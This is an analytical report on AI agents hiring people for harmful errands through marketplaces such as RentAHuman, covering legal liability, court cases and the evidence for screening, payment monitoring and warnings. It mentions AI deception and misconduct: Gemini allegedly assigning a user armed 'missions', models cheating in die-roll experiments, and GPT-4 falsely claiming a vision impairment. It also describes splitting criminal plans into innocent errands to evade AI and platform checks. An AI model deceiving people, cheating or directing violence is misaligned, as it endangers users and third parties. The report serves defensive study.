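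That status matters if the photographer falls on the building's steps. In the US, workers' compensation normally covers employees injured at work, regardless of fault, but usually excludes independent contractors. Unlike Luna's shop staff, who are employees, the photographer would have to rely on their own insurance or prove that someone, perhaps the building's owner, was negligent.

Cancellation raises a similar problem. If the AI agent accepts the photographer and then withdraws the job while they are on the bus, they may have a claim for breach of contract against the account's owner, unless the platform's terms allow cancellation. Few people would sue an unknown customer, possibly in another country, over $25. Cancelled postings were common in the RentAHuman sample, so this may come up often, though the records don't show whether anybody had started work.

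A recruit who knowingly takes a criminal job is even worse off, because courts generally won't enforce an agreement to commit a crime. Earl's men could press their contacts for payment, but they could hardly have sued them.

### Has anyone argued that "the AI told me to"?

There is no known criminal case in which someone hired by an AI agent has argued in their defence that they were following its instructions. That defence would be weak in most countries, since an order from a human boss doesn't usually excuse a crime either. Duress can excuse one, but in England it requires a threat of death or serious injury, so an offer of payment wouldn't qualify.

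"The AI told me it was legal to take the documents because the client owned them" is a much better argument. If a court accepts that the recruit believed this, the recruit may not be guilty at all. The messages would show what the AI said, but not whether the recruit believed it.

The best-known English case of an AI encouraging an offender is that of Jaswant Singh Chail. Krook argues that a human who had said what Chail's chatbot said would probably have been guilty too, because even slight encouragement can be enough in English law. But that person's guilt would not have excused Chail.

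Krook also writes that the judge, Hilliard, found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. But when Hilliard summarised his conclusions, he treated Chail's belief that he could reach a being called Sarai through the app as one sign of Chail's psychosis. He reduced the sentence on each charge by about a sixth for mental disorder and by a further third for pleading guilty, but gave no separate reduction for anything the chatbot had said. He still considered Chail's responsibility significant, because Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill.

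A Maine court also focused on illness. Samuel Whittemore killed his wife and attacked his mother in February 2025, after using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day. Bangor Daily News (2025) reports that he believed robots were taking over the world, and that a judge found him not criminally responsible. Psychologists had testified that he had bipolar disorder with psychotic features. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1491* (2026) notes that reporting on the case doesn't establish that ChatGPT told him to be violent.

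Courts have more experience with people who trusted an AI's false statements, mostly in legal documents. In September 2026, New Mexico's Supreme Court held a defence lawyer in contempt over a murder appeal, according to The News International's *ChatGPT made up police testimony in New Mexico murder appeal* (2026). The lawyer said he had used ChatGPT to summarise the trial, and it had invented police testimony. The University of Salford's *Generative AI and the courts*, a commentary on an English judgment, sums up the rule as "tools are neutral, users are accountable".

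A London judge was more lenient with a mother who had used AI to argue her own case. *London court absolves mother after AI use* (Gazette.ie, 2025) reports that he cleared her of any intention to mislead the court and noted how hard it is for people without lawyers to make legal arguments. Unlike a lawyer, she had no professional duty to check what she filed. If criminal courts reasoned in the same way, they might be more willing to forgive an inexperienced recruit who believed an AI than an accountant who moved money because an AI said it was fine. Neither case involved a crime committed on an AI's instructions, so this is only an analogy.

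Families have started to use the argument in civil courts to claim money from AI companies. The estate of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself is suing in California, arguing that ChatGPT foreseeably reinforced his delusions, Mealey's reported in *ChatGPT Reinforced Delusions, Led To Murder-Suicide, Man's Estate Says* (2026).

Another California lawsuit, against Google, alleges something much closer to recruitment. Beck's *When A.I. Helps Kill* describes the claim that Google's Gemini chatbot gave Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who considered it his wife, a series of missions to free it. He allegedly went armed to a cargo area at Miami airport to intercept a truck and kill any witnesses, but no truck came. He killed himself a few days later. Google replied that Gemini had referred him to a crisis line several times. When Beck wrote, the judge had not yet ruled on Google's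 request to dismiss the case. If the truck had come and Gavalas had survived, a criminal court would probably have had to decide how much the chatbot's instructions mattered.

Prosecutors in Florida are considering whether an AI developer could share the blame for a shooting at Florida State University. In April 2026, the state's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave before the shooting, according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies that its chatbot was responsible. The investigation had not replaced the case against the suspected gunman, who was still awaiting trial for murder.

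## Which safeguards and detection methods work?

No published study appears to have measured whether any safeguard makes people less likely to carry out harmful tasks for an AI system. The closest evidence comes from fraud prevention, where direct warnings have worked in several trials but one bank's mass message had no detectable effect. Simple screening can catch postings that openly ask for abusive work. A harmless-looking errand like the $25 photograph is much harder to stop, because little about it would look suspicious to the platform or the recruit.

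### Seven simple rules for screening postings

RentAHuman seems to have done little screening in its first weeks. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the site never took down requests for 100 accounts with shared passwords, and that several doubtful postings carried its "certified" badge. Ordinary defences against bots wouldn't have helped, because the site invites software to use it and the signs of abuse are in what a posting asks for.

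The two researchers therefore wrote seven rules and applied them to the 303 postings they had collected.

| What the rule looks for | Postings flagged | Judged abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Words about creating accounts | 8 | 8 |
| Signs of a shared password or login | 4 | 4 |
| Payment or contact outside the platform | 18 | 18 |
| Requests for help with login codes | 1 | 1 |
| Demands for confidentiality or impersonation | 2 | 2 |
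| Many places at a low price | 35 | 34 |
| Paid following on social media | 5 | 5 |
| Any of the seven | 52 | 51 |

The rows add up to more than 52 because some postings matched several rules.

The rules got 51 out of 52 right, but the test was easy. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the postings, then scored them on the same postings. They argue that labelling first prevents circularity. It does help keep the rules from influencing the labels, but the labels can still influence the rules, since someone who has just read 303 postings knows which words the abusive ones contain. A fair test would use postings from a later month that neither researcher had seen.

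The rules did influence two of the labels. They flagged two postings that one researcher had considered borderline, and after discussing them again, the two researchers counted both as abusive. If they had counted both as legitimate, the rules would have produced three false alarms instead of one.

The six types of abuse add up to only 35 postings, so at least 16 of the 51 correct flags are for postings that the paper doesn't assign to any type. Some of these flags must come from the rule about many places at a low price. That rule had 34 correct flags but can have matched at most 30 of the 35 postings, because the other five offered a single place each.

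The 16 missing postings may well be abusive, but the paper doesn't describe them, so readers can't check. If all of them were harmless, 17 of the 52 flags, or about one in three, would be wrong.

### How many flags would be false alarms?

If the paper's figures are right, the rules flagged one of 252 harmless postings, or about 0.4%. Even at a rate this low, most flagged postings can be harmless when abuse is rare.

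Suppose a platform receives 10,000 postings, ten of them harmful, and its rules flag one harmless posting in 250. If the rules catch nine of the ten harmful postings, they also flag about 40 harmless ones. Staff then have about 49 flags to check, and fewer than one in five is right. In the RentAHuman sample, nearly every flag was right, partly because the researchers judged a much larger share of postings, one in six, to be abusive.

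One false alarm is also too few to estimate the rate well. The result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.2%, which would produce about 220 false alarms in the example, and only about one flag in 25 would be correct.

How much false flags matter depends on what the platform does with a flag. At two minutes per posting, a person could check 49 flags in less than two hours. But if the platform automatically blocks every flagged customer, it turns away 40 honest ones to stop nine others. Some sites' rules leave room for this. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, lets the company act against activity it merely suspects of breaking the rules.

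Rules like these will also catch less as criminals adapt. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a careful customer could reword a request for accounts or split one posting with many places into several smaller ones.

### Why screening misses split plans

None of the seven rules would flag the $25 photograph task. It needs one person, pays a normal price and has no suspicious words in its description, and the worker uploads the picture through the app. The rules wouldn't flag the call to reception or the van hire either. A stricter rule against photographing entrances would mostly hinder property companies and insurers.

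A platform could instead look for the whole plan by linking tasks that share a requester, payment source or location. Mehta and Deshkumar used some links of this kind to study automation. They found that one account had posted under three names but kept the same identifier in the site's records. They also found 55 groups of postings with nearly identical titles, and traced jobs posted with two access keys to a single automated system.

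Comparing titles finds similar jobs, but the parts of a split plan can look completely different, so location may be more useful. A search by address would show that somebody had ordered a photograph of an entrance, a call to the reception desk and a van for the same building in one week. A company moving its offices there might order the same things, so a link between tasks doesn't prove that anything is wrong, but it is a good reason for staff to ask the customer about them.

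Linking also puts privacy at risk, because the platform would need a searchable record of who had taken an interest in each address and which workers had gone there. A leak could reveal that a journalist was investigating a company, or show a stalker where someone lives. The platform could reduce this risk by searching for links only after a posting has raised suspicion, but a plan made up entirely of innocent-looking errands might never trigger a search.

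A criminal can also use a different platform for each errand. Platforms would have to share their records to link those errands, which would make the privacy problem worse. Nobody appears to have published a test of linking errands on a marketplace where AI agents hire people, so it isn't known whether the benefits would justify the loss of privacy.

### Finding out who is asking

RentAHuman advises customers on its homepage to check a worker's verification before hiring. The page doesn't mention any check on the customer, although a worker who goes to an address chosen by a stranger has at least as much reason to want one.

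If the platform verified which person or company owns each AI agent, police would have somebody to question after a crime. The platform could also alert an honest owner whose agent began to order strange errands. Verification would not help recruits learn what a task was for.

Criminals could get around checks on requesters by hiring people to pass them, so the checks might increase demand for such recruits. The marketplace sample already included jobs of this kind, such as the offer of $150 for each verified financial account. The checks would still make anonymity more expensive, and each extra person involved could report the scheme.

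#### Would it help to know that the requester is an AI?

Mehta and Deshkumar also want platforms to label requests from AI agents accurately. RentAHuman's servers already assign each posting an identifier that shows whether it came through the website or a software channel. The site could display this information without relying on what customers say about themselves. The label would sometimes be wrong, because the channel doesn't prove who is asking.

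The experiments described earlier had mixed results on whether such a label would change what people do. Knowing that the source was an AI made people less willing to obey a supervisor's unethical instructions, but no less willing to follow dishonest advice.

A label saying that a task comes from an AI would probably put off some people who dislike working for one, whether or not the task is harmful, but do little to deter those who badly need the money. Showing who owns the AI agent and what the result is for might help more. The owner could lie about the purpose, but if their name had been verified, the lie would be useful evidence later.

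### Following the payments

Banks already monitor accounts for signs of money muling, such as a student's account that suddenly receives thousands of pounds and sends them abroad the same day. The Western Australian government cites industry reporting that Australia's major banks closed almost 13,000 suspected mule accounts in the 2023–24 financial year. The bank ANZ flagged about 4,000 high-risk accounts for investigation between September 2025 and March 2026, according to *Australian authorities warn of rising money mule scams targeting students* (Popov, 2026).

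These figures show that banks are active, but not how often they are right. They also don't show whether criminals now move less money, since a recruiter who loses one account can look for another.

There is better evidence that banks can stop individual mules. Jeffreson and colleagues found that some of their interviewees stopped only because the bank or the police stepped in. Freezing an account works even when the mule trusts the recruiter completely. But mistakes can do serious harm, because some former mules had trouble finding work or housing after banks closed their accounts and recorded them as fraud risks.

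This kind of monitoring should work just as well if an AI agent recruits the mule, since the money moves in the same way. It would do little to detect errands, because a $25 payment for a photograph looks like any other small payment. The recruit may also be paid without using a bank. According to Bundesregierung's *Einsatz und Gefährdungslage durch sogenannte Wegwerfagenten (Low Level Agenten)* (2026), the German federal government's answer to parliamentary questions, low-level agents are usually paid in cryptocurrency or through online payment services.

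A marketplace is better placed than a bank to detect abuse because it knows what each payment is for. It could require customers to pay through its escrow system and look for any customer who hires an unusual number of strangers. Requiring escrow wouldn't inconvenience many people, since only 13 of the 303 postings on RentAHuman gave a price in cryptocurrency. The researchers judged all 18 postings that moved payment or contact off the site to be abusive, so flagging such postings is one of the more promising rules to test on new data.

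### What AI developers can do

An AI developer may be able to stop a harmful plan that a hiring platform can't see because the plan has been split into separate errands. If a burglar asks an AI agent to plan a break-in, the whole plan is in that conversation before the agent divides it up. If the agent refuses at that point, it protects the building even if neither the platform nor the recruits would have noticed anything suspicious.

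But the burglar can hide the purpose from the AI too, for instance by asking for pictures of entrances for an accessibility survey. The model may also go along with a request it should refuse. In the die-roll experiments, most models cheated when asked to, unless their instructions contained a specific ban in the right place. And someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer can remove its safeguards.

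Many developers test new models for deception and manipulation and publish the results in system cards. These tests typically put the model in a staged situation and record whether it lies or applies pressure. They can reveal deception, as when GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment, but a model that passes may still behave differently outside the test. Even a completely honest AI agent could hire a photographer for a burglar who had deceived it, because it would only be repeating what it had been told.

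#### Limits on hiring and spending

Developers and owners can also limit what an AI agent may do without permission. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the software connecting AI agents to a marketplace should require a person's approval for risky types of task. They also suggest that the marketplace should limit how many jobs each account can post and require approval for jobs with an unusual price or number of places.

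Requiring approval before an AI agent hires someone would help most when the agent departs from its instructions. The company that expected its agent to send stern letters about a debt would see a request to hire someone to photograph the tenant's entrance, and would probably ask why. A spending limit alone might not catch this $25 job, because many businesses let software spend more than that without approval.

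Requiring the owner's approval would not stop a criminal owner, who would approve the request. An honest owner who receives dozens of requests a day may also begin to approve them without reading, so it would make sense to ask for approval whenever an AI agent wants to hire a person, but let it make small purchases by itself. Nobody seems to have tested how many unwanted hires this would prevent.

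### Do public warnings stop recruits?

In September 2025, Germany's federal criminal police and three intelligence services launched a campaign called "Kein Wegwerf-Agent werden!" ("Don't become a disposable agent!"). According to the police's announcement (BKA, 2025), the campaign aimed to get social media users to ignore recruiters and report them to the authorities. The police warned that sabotage or spying for a foreign service could bring up to ten years in prison in especially serious cases.

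In May 2026, the German government concluded that the campaign had achieved its goal because it had received public attention. But attention measures reach, and the campaign's original aim was to change what people do. The government declined, on security grounds, to say how many recruitment attempts it knew of, and the federal prosecutor's registers don't record whether a suspect was a low-level agent. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether fewer people are accepting offers.

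The government advises that users can't tell at first glance that an account belongs to an intelligence service, but may be able to work it out from the tasks it offers or from very secretive behaviour. This could help someone whom Privet Bot asks to burn military vehicles, but is much less useful to someone asked to photograph a street.

Campaigns against money muling also lack measurements of how many people they stop from becoming mules. In Australia, the crime-reporting organisation Crime Stoppers is spending $2.55 million on a six-month campaign aimed at students, especially those from abroad. It works with universities, student housing providers and migration agents because students may trust them more than an advertisement. In VU Amsterdam's *How youth become money mules* (2025), the criminologist Luuk Bekkers says that campaigns can make young people more aware of the risks, but he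 doesn't report a measured effect on how many become mules.

In the Home Office survey, 53% of respondents had never heard of money muling or didn't know what it meant. Jeffreson and colleagues report that participants wanted campaigns to focus on personal consequences, such as losing a bank account or being unable to get a mortgage, because criminality can seem abstract. Nobody appears to have compared this approach with warning people about prison.

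#### A mass message that made no difference

One bank's warning has been properly tested, although it addressed potential fraud victims rather than recruits. In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord sent customers over 40 a message through its online banking site, telling them to hang up on callers who asked for personal information, even if the callers claimed to be from the bank or the police.

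*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) found no sign that the message reduced fraud. The study used data on 247 fraud victims and 1,200 other customers. It compared how fraud changed after the message among people over and under 40, and separately looked for a sudden difference in fraud at age 40. With so few victims, the study could have missed a small benefit, and some customers may never have opened the message.

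#### Direct warnings that did work

Jensen and colleagues also review three trials in which warnings reached people more directly. In the first, volunteers phoned people whose names the FBI had found on fraudsters' call lists, warning some about telemarketing fraud and asking the others about television. Within five days, the researchers tried a fake sales pitch on both groups, and those who had been warned were less likely to fall for it.

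A larger trial, with 895 past victims, found that phone warnings still helped after two or four weeks. In a third trial, a short video or text made people less interested in fraudulent investments, and the effect lasted at least six months if they also received a reminder after three months.

Recruits may be harder to persuade than potential victims, who protect their own savings by heeding a warning. The student would have to give up $40. But a marketplace can easily show its warning at the right moment, such as when someone applies to open an account for a customer. Timely information can also reach people who are already involved, as the Home Office survey did with Linda.

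Tests of such a warning should also count how many honest jobs people turn down. A message that made workers suspicious of every customer would lead them to accept fewer harmful tasks, but they would also lose a lot of legitimate work.

### Answering an excuse before someone uses it

A warning about the danger may not affect someone who already has an excuse. The student can believe that fraud is a serious problem and still think that an empty account can't hurt anyone. Researchers in workplace security have tried to answer such excuses directly.

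In *Don't Even Think About It!*, Barlow, Warkentin and colleagues (2018) gave full-time workers different messages about their employer's security rules and then asked if they would break a rule in an imagined situation. Explaining why the rules mattered made people slightly less willing to break them. Saying other employees wouldn't break them had no effect. Messages that argued against excuses worked best, and when the situation suggested an excuse, they were the only kind that worked.

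This last result is especially relevant to recruits, because recruiters often supply the excuse. Before the customer can suggest that nobody gets hurt, the student might see a message such as, "The account is empty today, but the next deposit could be somebody's savings, and the account is in your name."

*Can Individuals' Neutralization Techniques Be Overcome?* (Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance, 2020) describes a test of a similar idea in the United Arab Emirates office of an energy company. Of the 98 employees, 87 attended training on choosing strong passwords. Some sessions also included arguments against eight techniques of neutralization, or excuses, that people use to justify weak passwords. Four came from Sykes and Matza's original list, and later researchers had added the rest.

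Compared with the ordinary training, these sessions made people less ready to accept five of the eight excuses and more inclined to use strong passwords. The effects were modest, explaining about 4% to 9% of the variation in how readily people accepted each of the five. The extra arguments had no clear effect on excuses that compared weak passwords with something worse. Recruiters use the same kind of comparison to make muling sound acceptable when they say it is better than selling drugs.

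The evidence is weakest for denial of responsibility, the excuse closest to "the AI told me to". The paper counts it among the five, but its test statistic was 3.48, below the 3.96 or so that the usual two-sided test requires with this many people. The employees also chose their own sessions to fit their schedules, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Siponen and colleagues found that the benefits persisted three weeks later, but only 20 people answered that survey, and all had received the extra training.

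Both studies measured what people said they would do, and neither offered participants money to choose a bad password. The results are a good reason to test whether messages that counter excuses work on a marketplace, but not to assume that they do.

### Which measures have the best evidence?

The table ranks the measures by how strong the evidence is that they would reduce harmful recruitment. The last column shows whether a measure works only if the recruit becomes suspicious.

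| Measure | Best evidence so far | Does it depend on the recruit's doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct warnings close to the time of an offer | Trials with potential fraud victims | Yes |
| Specific bans in an AI model's instructions | Experiments on older models, with mixed results | No |
| Messages that answer an excuse | Two studies of what office workers said they would do | Yes |
| Screening rules | One test, on the same postings the researchers had read before writing the rules | No |
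| Payment monitoring | Numbers of closed accounts and interviews with former mules | No |
| Labels for AI requesters | Related experiments with conflicting results | Yes |
| Linking tasks, identity checks and limits on hiring | No test on recruitment | No |
| Mass campaigns | Reach only, and no detectable effect in the Danish study of fraud victims | Yes |

Mass campaigns come last because the closest test suggests they do little, whereas the measures just above them are untested and might work well. Some of those untested measures may also be the only ones that could protect a building from the unwitting photographer, who has no reason to be suspicious. A platform shouldn't neglect them just because warnings are easier to study.

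Measures that rely on doubt can also fail because a plan often needs only one person to say yes. The median posting on RentAHuman received 29 applications. Suppose 29 people apply for a harmful errand, and a warning makes each of them 90% likely to refuse. If they decide independently, there is still a 95% chance that at least one accepts, whereas removing the posting stops all of them.

Warnings become much more useful if the people who refuse also report the posting. If just 5% of them do, the platform has about a 74% chance of receiving at least one report. A marketplace should therefore put a report button next to its warning and have someone read the reports quickly, before another applicant does the job.
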